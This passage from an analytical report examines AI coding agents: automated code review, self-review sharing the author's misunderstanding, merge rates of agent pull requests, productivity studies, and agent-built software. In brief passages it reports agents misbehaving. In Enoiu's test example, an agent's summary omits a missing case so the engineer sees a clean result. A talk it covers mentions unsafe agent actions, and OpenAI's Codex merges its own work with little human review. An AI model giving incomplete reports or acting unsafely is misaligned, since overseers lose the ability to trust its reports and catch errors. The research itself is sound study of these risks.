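A reviewer could flag every bug by commenting on every line. *CR-Bench* (2026) describes a trade-off in which agents either miss serious faults or bury them among comments that aren't worth reading. CRBugBench does not measure this trade-off. Opus 5 wrote about six findings per review, and the scoring considered only whether one of them matched the known bug.

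Companies that use automated review report fairly few false alarms. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a system at ByteDance whose comments were correct 75% of the time. At Ericsson, developers rated 96% of 206 findings correct and 69% of those important enough to fix, so about two-thirds of all the findings were worth acting on. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers complained that the AI missed important issues, wrote long-winded comments, and gave wrong advice when it hadn't looked beyond the pull request.

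Open-source developers have been less receptive. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code edits that agents suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. Because agents made more than three times as many suggestions, developers adopted roughly 14,500 edits from each group. They left about 73,000 of the agents' suggestions unused, compared with 11,000 from people. The agents' adopted edits added more length and complexity to the code than people's did.

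Developers may ignore a correct review comment or accept one that fixes nothing. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) mentions a deployment at Beko, an appliance maker, where developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, but notes that someone can close a comment thread or apply the suggested edit without repairing the fault.

An AI review that reports more issues doesn't necessarily help the human reviewer. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

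### Automated review overtakes human review

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that automated review had overtaken human review at a mid-sized software company, a finding Gullstrand Heander and colleagues also mention. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

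By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, passing the share with a human review soon after the goal was announced. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

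The share of changes that the company later had to undo didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, He and colleagues warn that this measure misses defects that nobody notices and code that becomes hard to maintain. A rate limiter that is too generous to business customers could easily go unnoticed for months. The result also comes from a single company unusually keen on AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a sign of the same trend in open-source AI research projects, where human reviewers were writing fewer comments per line of code.

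### The audits behind PHP's emergency fixes

AI-assisted review can also find serious faults in mature code. On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by up to 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws. Either could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that both were rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

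People had already come close to finding the problem, according to *php2shell* by the security firm Calif. A 2020 report that PHP could run out of memory in certain conditions attracted little attention. Auditors came across the same issue in 2024, but it went unfixed because they didn't prove that an attacker could exploit it. Calif started its own audit with GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026 and found a critical flaw within days. A team at Google-owned Wiz later found both flaws independently with models from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* notes that PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes.

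The case is good evidence that people working with AI can find important faults that earlier reviews missed, but weaker evidence that agents can do so alone. Calif says that others had already done extensive AI-assisted audits of PHP, and that its own audit succeeded after it asked questions based on a colleague's earlier research. Calif considered knowledge of PHP's history more important than the choice of model. One success also does not show how many flaws such audits miss.

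The PHP audit was part of Patch the Planet, a larger programme that OpenAI runs with security firms. In its first week, it found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Human experts separate real vulnerabilities from plausible false alarms, because maintainers are already short of time.

### When the author and the reviewer share a mistake

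An agent that checks its own work has a harder problem than the PHP auditors, who were looking for other people's mistakes, because its checks start from the same understanding of the task as its work did. In the earlier example of a limit per user or per account, one misreading of "customer" went into the specification, the code and the test, so a reviewer comparing them would find nothing wrong.

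Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes, 100 of which are faulty, and authors fix every fault that the reviewer finds. If an independent reviewer misses 20% of the faults, 20 faulty changes are merged, or 2% of all the changes.

Now suppose the reviewer shares the author's misunderstanding on half of the faults and misses all 50 of those. The reviewer also misses 20% of the other 50, which adds 10. The overall miss rate is now 60%, and 6% of the changes are merged with a fault.

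In general, let f be the share of changes that are faulty, s the share of faults that come from a shared misunderstanding, and m the reviewer's miss rate on the rest:

share merged with a fault = f × [s + (1 – s) × m]

The formula shows which improvements would help most:

| Change to the review | Changes merged with a fault |
|---|---|
| None (f = 10%, s = 50%, m = 20%) | 6.0% |
| The reviewer misses only 5% of the other faults | 5.25% |
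| A second reviewer with the same misunderstandings also checks everything | 5.2% |
| The reviewer shares the misunderstanding on only a quarter of the faults | 4.0% |
| Tests from an outside source catch 80% of the shared faults | 2.0% |

The third row assumes the two reviewers' other misses are independent. Even a reviewer that caught all the other faults would leave 5%. Once half of the faults are shared, making the check independent helps much more than making it more thorough.

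These numbers are only an illustration, and the true value of s is unknown. It can't be estimated from CRBugBench, because many of the benchmark's bugs predate coding agents, so the agents were mostly reviewing code that people wrote. But Khatri's repeated runs suggest that s could be substantial for an agent reviewing its own work, since the same agent tended to pass or fail a given task every time. Self-review also happens in practice. Zhong and colleagues found only 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, but in 94% of them the same agent had written the code.

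A person can break the circle, but only by questioning the tests as well as reading the results. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) describes overreliance as accepting an agent's tests, arguments or summaries as assurance without challenging them enough. It lists twelve forms, including accepting expected results that have little support, as happened with the rate limiter. Others include accepting the agent's choice of what to test and assuming that it will ask for help when it needs to.

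Several forms can combine. In Enoiu's example, one agent rewrites some tests after the requirements for an industrial control system change, then asks a second agent to check how inputs interact. The second agent reports no failures but has checked only simple cases. A third agent notices that an important case is missing, but the summary omits this, so the engineer sees a clean result. Enoiu offers no data on how often this happens, but the list provides useful questions for anyone inclined to take passing tests as proof.

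### Making the check more independent

The easiest remedy is to use a different model as the reviewer. This should help with mistakes peculiar to one model, but different models can share tendencies, as the four agents in Zhu and colleagues' design experiments did. A different model will also repeat the mistake if it reads the same faulty specification. It therefore seems sensible to give the reviewer the user's original request and have it work out what the change should do before it reads the author's description.

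There are also cheaper ways to find ordinary bugs than adding reviewers. Yang and colleagues found that using several agents improved bug detection by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost, while instructing a single agent to explore more widely improved it by 5.8% at 1.1 times the cost.

It may also help to have the reviewer ask questions. In Zhong and colleagues' data, human reviewers used 31% of their comments on human-written code to try to understand the change, for example by asking why the author had removed something. Over 95% of agents' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. Asking "Why is the limit per user?" would have exposed the shop's problem, even though the question isn't a bug report.

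Tests from an outside source address the shared misunderstanding more directly. The shop's manager knows that the contracts promise 100 requests per account, so a test based on the manager's own example would fail on the faulty limiter. An agent can turn the example into a test, so the manager doesn't need to write code. But the example must come from someone who knows what the shop wants, and the test protects only the behaviour it covers. Outside tests can also be wrong, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro showed.

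An agent can test its program against an existing one that is known to work, by giving both the same inputs and investigating any difference. The existing program can supply an almost unlimited number of expected results. This method helped the agents that rebuilt the atlas database tool, and a team building a compiler can use an established one such as GCC in the same way. When an agent reorganises the shop's code without meaning to change what it does, it can compare the new version with the old one. However, the method copies the existing program's faults along with its correct behaviour, and it can't check features that the existing program lacks.

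Formal verification is the most thorough check of code against a specification. Someone writes the specification as a mathematical statement, and a proof shows that the program satisfies it for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs it runs. An agent can write the proof, because a separate program such as Lean checks each step by fixed rules and rejects invalid proofs regardless of which model wrote them.

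The proof is only as good as the specification. Let A(u, t) be the number of requests that the API accepts from user u in minute t. The agent might prove that

A(u, t) ≤ 100 for every user u and every minute t.

The proof could be flawless, but the shop needed a limit on the sum over all the users of each account:

Σ A(u, t) ≤ 100 for every account and every minute t, summing over the account's users.

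Even this specification is incomplete, because an API that refuses every request satisfies it. The specification must also require the API to accept valid requests below the limit. If the proof covers a counter on a single server, it doesn't apply to a shop that runs four servers with separate counters. Formal verification lets a person check a few lines of specification instead of the whole program, but that person still has to know what the shop promised its customers.

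## What happens in real projects when agents contribute?

Agents now draft a large share of the pull requests on GitHub, and projects merge most of those that researchers have studied. Developers who use agents produce much more code than before, but the amount of released software has grown far less. Nobody yet knows how the extra code will hold up over several years.

### Counting agents' pull requests

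Most research on agents' work in real projects draws on one dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) from 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025. A curated set of 33,596 pull requests also includes reviews, comments and code changes. This set covers 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again.

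Researchers identify an agent's pull request by the marks the agent leaves. For *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) searched for branch names starting with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/" to find work by Codex, Copilot and Cursor, for Devin's own account, and for the line Claude Code adds to name Claude as co-author. A developer can rename the branch or delete the line, and the work then looks human. Russo (2026) points out in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that when studies compare agent and human pull requests, a "human" one is only one where nobody found a trace of an agent.

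According to newer GitHub figures reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026), agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September 2026, more than 100 times the number in the whole AIDev dataset. That was about six times as many as in March, and agents' share of pull requests rose from 17% to over 40%. These numbers imply that other pull requests also increased, from roughly 90 million to as many as 165 million, although some of those may have come from agents GitHub didn't recognise.

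Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports a lower share, with 21% of the 1,805 recent public pull requests it sampled carrying a visible mark of an agent. GitHub can probably detect agents that leave no public mark, which would explain part of the difference. Amplifying also attributes 83% of agents' visible output to Claude Code, although it counts commits for some agents and pull requests for others. Claude Code accounts for only about 2% of the pull requests in two of the AIDev studies below, so their results mostly concern other agents, running on models that are now more than a year old.

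### Which pull requests do projects merge?

Three studies of overlapping data give different merge rates for the same agents. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, used only pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, from projects with permissive licences. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, used only those with a human comment, from projects with at least 500 stars. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used all the closed pull requests they could find in Python projects up to November 2025, including those nobody had discussed.

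| Agent | Pinna and colleagues | Peralta and colleagues | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 77.9% | 71.0% | 90.0% |
| Cursor | 74.5% | 71.4% | 53.8% |
| Claude Code | 71.9% | 61.0% | 75.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 68.0% | 58.7% | 69.4% |
| Devin | 61.6% | 53.6% | 37.8% |
| All five | 69.3% | 63.1% | 77.4% |

Devin ranks last in every column, but Cursor's rank varies from first to fourth. A merge rate of 70% for an agent therefore means little without a description of the sample. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues of 157 open-source projects, which merged 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of human ones.

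Merge rates also vary by type of task. In Pinna and colleagues' sample, projects merged 84.0% of routine chores and 82.1% of documentation changes, but only 66.1% of new features, 66.0% of bug fixes and 55.4% of performance improvements. Agents may be better at the simpler work, or reviewers may be less strict about it. Either way, the overall merge rate of an agent that mostly writes documentation will overstate how well it does on other tasks.

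Averages over time can also mislead. Devin's merge rate rose from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, and its record includes months before some of the other agents existed. In the 11 weeks when all five agents were active, Devin and Copilot both had a merge rate of 68.0%. Devin had a clearer weakness in bug fixes. Over the whole period, projects merged 45.6% of its fixes, compared with 83.0% of Codex's.

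### Why do projects reject agents' work?

Peralta and colleagues read 353 of agents' rejected pull requests to find out why they were rejected. In 35.7% of them, the agent had visibly failed, for example because tests failed or a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons unrelated to code quality: the change duplicated other work, somebody had only been trying out the agent, or the pull request had gone stale. The remaining 33.1% showed no reason, often because somebody had closed them without a comment.

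This changes the comparison between agents. Combining the reasons in the sample with each agent's overall merge rate gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests:

| Outcome, per 100 closed pull requests | OpenAI Codex | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 71 | 54 |
| Rejected after a visible failure by the agent | 14 | 11 |
| Rejected for reasons of workflow | 5 | 21 |
| Rejected with no visible reason | 10 | 14 |

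Devin's merge rate was 17 points lower than Codex's, but it had no more visible failures. Even if every unexplained rejection were counted as a failure, the totals would be 24 for Codex and 25 for Devin. These estimates are based on 113 inspected rejections for Codex and 153 for Devin, so they could be off by several points. Still, most of the gap in merge rates seems to come from how and where people used Devin.

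Agents don't always get their pull requests merged unaided. Among 364 merged pull requests, 15.4% needed visible help from a reviewer, who either gave feedback that the agent acted on or fixed the code directly. The help usually concerned missing tests, continuous integration set-up or the project's conventions. Reviewers helped with 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests, but only 1 of Codex's 167. Of all the merged pull requests, 79.1% had no visible revision, which could mean that the code was good or that nobody looked closely.

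### How much depends on the project?

Russo's figures suggest that people often spend little time reviewing agents' pull requests. Of the merged pull requests in AIDev's curated set, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of being opened. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. This may be partly because a project's own developers launch many of the agents. In a sample of 317 projects, owners or members launched the agents behind 44% of the agents' pull requests but wrote only 28% of the human ones.

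Russo then measured how much the waiting time depends on the project. The calculation splits the variation in waiting times into two parts, both on a logarithmic scale:

share between projects = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance between the typical waits of different projects, and σ² is the variance in waits among pull requests within the same project. The share would be close to 1 if one project always answered within an hour and another always took a week, and 0 if all projects had the same typical wait.

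For agents' pull requests the share was 0.39, even after Russo adjusted for the size and type of the change, the agent, and the project's popularity, language, size and age. Russo also compared agents with people in 280 projects, using a simpler set of adjustments:

- for agents, 1.09 / (1.09 + 2.53) = 0.30
- for people, 0.62 / (0.62 + 3.00) = 0.17

The receiving project therefore matters more for agents' work than for people's. Rejections show the same pattern. The cause is unclear, but formal rules can't explain much because only seven of 316 projects had a written policy on agents' contributions at the time. Agents' pull requests also varied more in size between projects than people's did, so some of the difference probably arises before anyone reviews the code.

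A published merge rate is a poor forecast for any particular team. The online shop would learn more by giving two agents similar tasks in its own repository.

### Agents' work on security

Siddiq and colleagues searched the curated set for security terms and checked the matches by hand, which left 1,293 pull requests, or about 4%. In these, agents more often added tests, documentation, safer settings or better error handling than fixed vulnerabilities. Projects merged these pull requests less often than agents' other work and took longer to review them. Long or complex pull requests were more likely to fail than those that merely mentioned a security topic.

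The extra caution is reassuring, but it applies only to changes described as security work. Suppose an agent adds an order-history page to the shop and accidentally lets customers see one another's addresses. Its description probably wouldn't mention security, so the change wouldn't be in this sample, and a reviewer might not scrutinize it as closely. The study is therefore evidence about how projects treat security work, not about how secure agents' ordinary code is.

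### How much of a company's code do agents write?

At some companies, agents write nearly all the code. Anthropic published a securities filing in October 2026 that included the share of its code written by Claude, and LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) used that figure in its headline. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports from an amended version of the filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

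This also happens at companies that don't build the models. By April 2026, the mid-sized software company that He and colleagues studied was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

The share of code that agents write is different from their share of the work, because somebody still has to decide what to build and whether it is good enough. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, describes Anthropic's separate measure for its research and development. Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, up from almost none in February, meaning it could do most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. In about 90% of the work, Claude did large parts under close human direction.

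### Does more code mean more software?

The company in He and colleagues' study set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer, and it succeeded. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Announcing the goal had little immediate effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI tools, then kept climbing and had roughly doubled after nine months.

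Output doubled over those months, but it is unclear how much of the increase came from AI, because other things changed too, including the models. After subtracting the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same, He and colleagues estimate that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Two stricter statistical methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, which could be due to chance, although the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

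The gain in pull requests doesn't seem to come from developers cutting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be chance. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in under a year.

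Reviewers took on the extra work. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge than the same author's other pull requests of similar size.

Merged code still has to go through later stages before anyone can use it as software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through those stages. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before most people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended.

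| What they counted | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. Their model has a parameter, the elasticity of substitution, for how easily more code can make up for less human effort. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If code (C) and human effort (H) matter equally, an assumption made here to keep the example simple, the standard formula for output is

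output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(–1/3)

When code (C) and human work (H) are both 1, output is 1. If agents double the code and people do no more than before, output rises to 1.21. Even with unlimited code, it would never exceed 1.26. A software team whose only release manager is already fully occupied can't release much more by generating more code.

Releases are an imperfect measure, however. A team that publishes a new version every month may put more into each one rather than publish more often. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

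App stores provide a separate check. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications had risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more mildly in Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in the three months after release hadn't risen on any of the four. The added applications may be poor, or good ones may need longer to find users. So far, the extra code has produced only modestly more software that people use.

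### What METR has found since its 2025 trial

METR's randomised trial of early 2025 is still the best-known evidence that AI can slow programmers down. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The result applies to the AI tools available from February to June 2025.

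A second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who had also been in the earlier trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Some participants also ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks developers were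 probably faster with AI by early 2026, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much faster.

METR has since tried other methods. It surveyed 349 technical workers, asking how much more value they created with AI and how much longer the same tasks would have taken without it. The two answers can differ because people choose different tasks once they have AI.

### How the results fit together

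These measures can differ widely, as a made-up week at the online shop shows. Without AI, a programmer completes four tasks of ten hours each. With an agent, the same tasks take eight hours each, and the programmer uses the eight hours saved to build a sales dashboard that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The shop still releases a new version every Friday.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Change |
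|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per ordinary task | 10 | 8 | 20% less |
| Pull requests | 4 | 5 | 25% more |
| Hours the same work would take by hand | 40 | 80 | 100% more |
| Releases | 1 | 1 | None |

All four rows describe the same week. The third is the most flattering because nobody at the shop had thought the dashboard was worth 40 hours. Epoch AI similarly warns that estimates of time saved overstate the productivity gain when some of the code would not have been worth writing without AI.

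METR's trials measured something like the first row, and He and colleagues measured the second. Demirer and colleagues compared several stages, from lines of code to releases. Anthropic's figure of 45 times refers to the amount of code, which also grew most in Demirer and colleagues' data.

The studies' settings also differ. METR's first trial used early-2025 tools on projects the developers already knew well. He et al. found the smallest gains in old repositories and the largest after months of practice, so a short trial in a mature codebase could easily miss most of the benefit. They also studied a company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and consider its results closer to an upper bound than an average.

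These differences don't resolve every conflict. Pinna and colleagues cite an earlier study by He and others, which found that open-source projects sped up after adopting Cursor but the gain faded after two months, whereas at the company it kept growing. Better tools and a determined management may explain the contrast, but neither study can establish that.

### Defects and maintenance after the merge

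The evidence on defects is fairly favorable to agents. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared how often bugs were introduced by 2,275 merged pull requests from agents and the same number from people. Agents did about as well as people or slightly better, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. But agents mainly worked on repetitive, well-defined tasks, which may carry less risk. The comparison also covers only code that projects had accepted, and in METR's maintainer study, reviewers rejected a good deal of agents' code that had passed the tests.

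At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but the number of reversals per developer grew to about 1.4 times its earlier level. Bug-fix pull requests rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while pull requests overall rose to 1.8 times. The faster growth in bug fixes could be a warning sign, or it could mean that developers finally had time for old bugs. He and colleagues had no bug reports to show which explanation was right. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

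Maintainability is harder to judge, because code can work correctly and still be difficult to change. He and colleagues cite *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that developers rewrite or delete agents' code more than other code. In the study of Cursor, complexity and automatic warnings about the code kept accumulating after the gain in speed had disappeared. Larsen and Moghaddam, by contrast, found almost no increase in structural faults in the six months after projects adopted agents. A controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, also cited by He and colleagues, found no penalty when new developers had to extend code that others had written with AI assistance.

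The mixed results may partly reflect how much people revised the code before accepting it, which few of these studies measured. The studies also cover only months, while companies keep software for decades. At He and colleagues' company, the oldest part of the codebase dates from 2012. A team that wants to spot problems earlier could track complexity and rewriting as well as reversals.

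## Can agents build a whole software product?

Agents have built large working programs in days or weeks. In three well-documented cases, they wrote a C compiler, a product that OpenAI uses internally, and a new version of Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript. In each case, a few engineers decided what to build and prepared the tests, rules and tools that guided the agents.

All three accounts come from companies that sell the agents. Anthropic made the compiler and has owned Bun since December 2025, and OpenAI described its own product. The compiler's source code is public, and at least one outside company has run the new Bun in production. OpenAI's product is internal, so outsiders can't check that account as easily.

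### A C compiler from scratch

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, Anthropic researcher Carlini described setting 16 agents to write a compiler for the C programming language. It had to be compatible with GCC, the established open-source compiler, and able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents wrote it in Rust, without internet access or outside libraries. Carlini wanted to find the limits of Claude Opus 4.6, not to make a commercial product.

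The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a version of Linux that starts up on three processor families and can compile well-known programs such as the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

The model generated 140 million tokens, or 1,400 for each line of the finished compiler. If a line of code takes 10 to 15 tokens, about one token in a hundred ended up in the product. The rest were presumably reasoning, commands, and code that the agents later replaced.

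The agents chose their own tasks, without a lead agent to assign them. Each agent had its own copy of the repository, and a short script started a new session whenever the last one ended. To claim a task, such as handling "if" statements, an agent added a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git (the program that manages the repository) accepted only the first file, and the second agent had to choose another task. An agent that finished a task merged in the others' changes, submitted its own and deleted its text file.

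These locks kept agents from doing the same task twice, but two agents with different tasks could still edit the same code. Merge conflicts were frequent, and the agents resolved them themselves. A few agents had standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code, improving the compiler's speed or criticising its design.

Carlini put most of the human effort into the tests, because agents working alone will solve whatever problem the tests define, even if it's the wrong one. He found good test suites, wrote scripts to build real programs, and added a test whenever a new kind of mistake appeared. The test program printed only a few lines, to save space in the agents' context windows.

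Agents would also spend hours running tests, so by default they ran only a random sample of 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so it could detect when it had broken something. The samples varied between agents, so together they still covered all the tests.

### How GCC helped to find faults

At first the agents could divide up the failing tests. The Linux kernel was harder to split up because it has a huge number of files but only one pass-or-fail result. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

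Carlini solved this by using two compilers on the same kernel. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files compiled with the agents' compiler. If it failed, the program could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again.

Suppose the agents' compiler handles 64 files in one trial and gets one wrong. GCC then compiles 32 of them instead. If the kernel now works, the bad file is among the 32 that GCC compiled; otherwise it is among the rest. Six rounds of halving narrow the 64 files to one. Each agent starts with a different random share of the files and will probably find a different bug, so all 16 can work at once again. The method can miss faults that appear only when two particular files go through the new compiler together, and finding those pairs took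 a further search.

This differs slightly from the comparison testing described earlier, in which an existing program supplies the expected results. Here the kernel was used to detect a fault and GCC to locate it. The method works only if the existing program and the new one produce interchangeable parts, as compilers do. An online shop, for example, couldn't swap in part of a competitor's checkout to find a fault in its own.

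### What the compiler still can't do

The compiler still depends on GCC in places. On ordinary PC processors, Linux begins in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage has to fit within 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this stage. The agents had also started on an assembler and a linker, which turn a compiler's output into a program that can run. These were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's in the demonstration.

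It can't yet replace an ordinary compiler either. Some projects don't build with it, and the programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Carlini says the Rust code is reasonable but nowhere near expert quality.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but only partly succeeded, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked. He had added continuous integration late in the project to prevent this, but it evidently didn't prevent all of it. Agents had the same trouble in SlopCodeBench and SWE-Milestone, where they also had to build on their own code.

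The limit depends on the model, though. The previous version, Opus 4.5, could produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real program. Models newer than Opus 4.6 would probably get further.

It's less clear how far the result extends to other kinds of software. People have written C compilers for decades, and textbooks explain how. Cutting off the internet stopped the agents from copying an existing compiler directly, but the model had probably seen the source code of several in training. The project is strong evidence that agents can build a large program of a well-understood type, but weaker evidence that they can build a kind of program nobody has built before.

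### OpenAI's product with no hand-written code

For the internal product, OpenAI's engineers decided not to write any code themselves. Lopopolo (2026) explains in OpenAI's *Harness engineering* that they chose this constraint to force themselves to build whatever the agents needed. They started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later it held about a million lines, all written by Codex, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team directing the work grew from three engineers to seven. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product, and a few outsiders were testing it.

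The million lines include documentation, internal tools and settings, so the application itself is smaller. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but gives no figure for what the agents cost.

Progress was slow in the early weeks, mainly because Codex lacked tools and structure. When it failed at something, the engineers asked what was missing, such as a tool, a rule or a document, and had Codex add it rather than write the code themselves. They also set priorities and turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria.

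The team imposed a strict architecture from the start. Lopopolo says companies usually postpone this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers. Each area of the product has the same layers, from basic data types up to the user interface, and dependencies between layers can run in only one direction. For example, if a shop's order page relies on its order service, the order service can't also rely on the order page. This prevents circular dependencies, which Larsen and Moghaddam included among their architectural smells.

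Linters, programs that check code against rules without running it, enforce the layers, limit file size and require consistent names. Codex wrote the linters too. When the agent breaks a rule, an error message with instructions for fixing the problem goes straight into its context window.

The rules control how the parts fit together but leave the details to Codex. For instance, every area must check the format of incoming data, but Codex can choose how.

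For each change, Codex starts a separate copy of the application and operates it in a browser. It can take screenshots, read the logs and measure how long each step takes. When fixing a bug, it can record one video of the failure and another of the application after the repair. Other agents then review the pull request, and Codex revises it until they have no more objections. People may also review it but don't have to, and Codex often merges its own work.

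Lopopolo admits that merging with so few checks would be irresponsible on a slower-paced project. The argument for it here is that agents can correct a mistake quickly, while waiting for a person delays the work. That's reasonable for an internal product whose users can report a broken page. It would be much riskier for the shop's payment system, where an error could charge thousands of customers before anybody corrected it.

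### Cleaning up after the agents

The product's code deteriorated as it grew. Codex copied the patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that agents follow existing code closely. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but they couldn't keep up.

They then wrote down principles, such as using one shared helper function instead of writing a new one each time. Agents now scan the code regularly for departures from these principles and open small pull requests to correct them, most of which a person can review in less than a minute. SlopCodeBench had no such clean-up, so OpenAI's experience suggests that some of the decline in that benchmark is avoidable. It also suggests that somebody has to plan and pay for the clean-up.

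Böckeler complained that OpenAI described no checks on whether the software did its job. That seems only partly fair, since Codex operates the application and people set acceptance criteria. But Lopopolo doesn't report how many faults reached users, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how well the checks work. Lopopolo also acknowledges not knowing how the architecture will hold up over several years.

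OpenAI has since used the approach for a product sold to outside customers. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) covers a November conference talk by OpenAI's Brian Yang, who described building ChatGPT's advertising product with Codex agents and no human-written code. The team used several layers of tests, isolated environments, and batched reviews of pull requests. The problems Yang listed again included slop, as well as unsafe actions by agents, and he advised adopting the method gradually.

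The talk's title mentions a $100 million product and six weeks of work. These figures suggest that the product matters commercially and that the agents worked fast, but neither measures quality.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs, installs the packages they depend on and runs their tests. Users download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains why Bun's creator wanted to change programming languages. Bun kept having memory faults, such as using memory after releasing it or never releasing it. Its original language, Zig, leaves most memory management to the programmer. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many programs that would misuse it.

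Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner thought that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to rewrite it and couldn't fix bugs or add features during that time, so the team would never have tried. Instead, Sumner spent 11 days in May 2026 directing agents running on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

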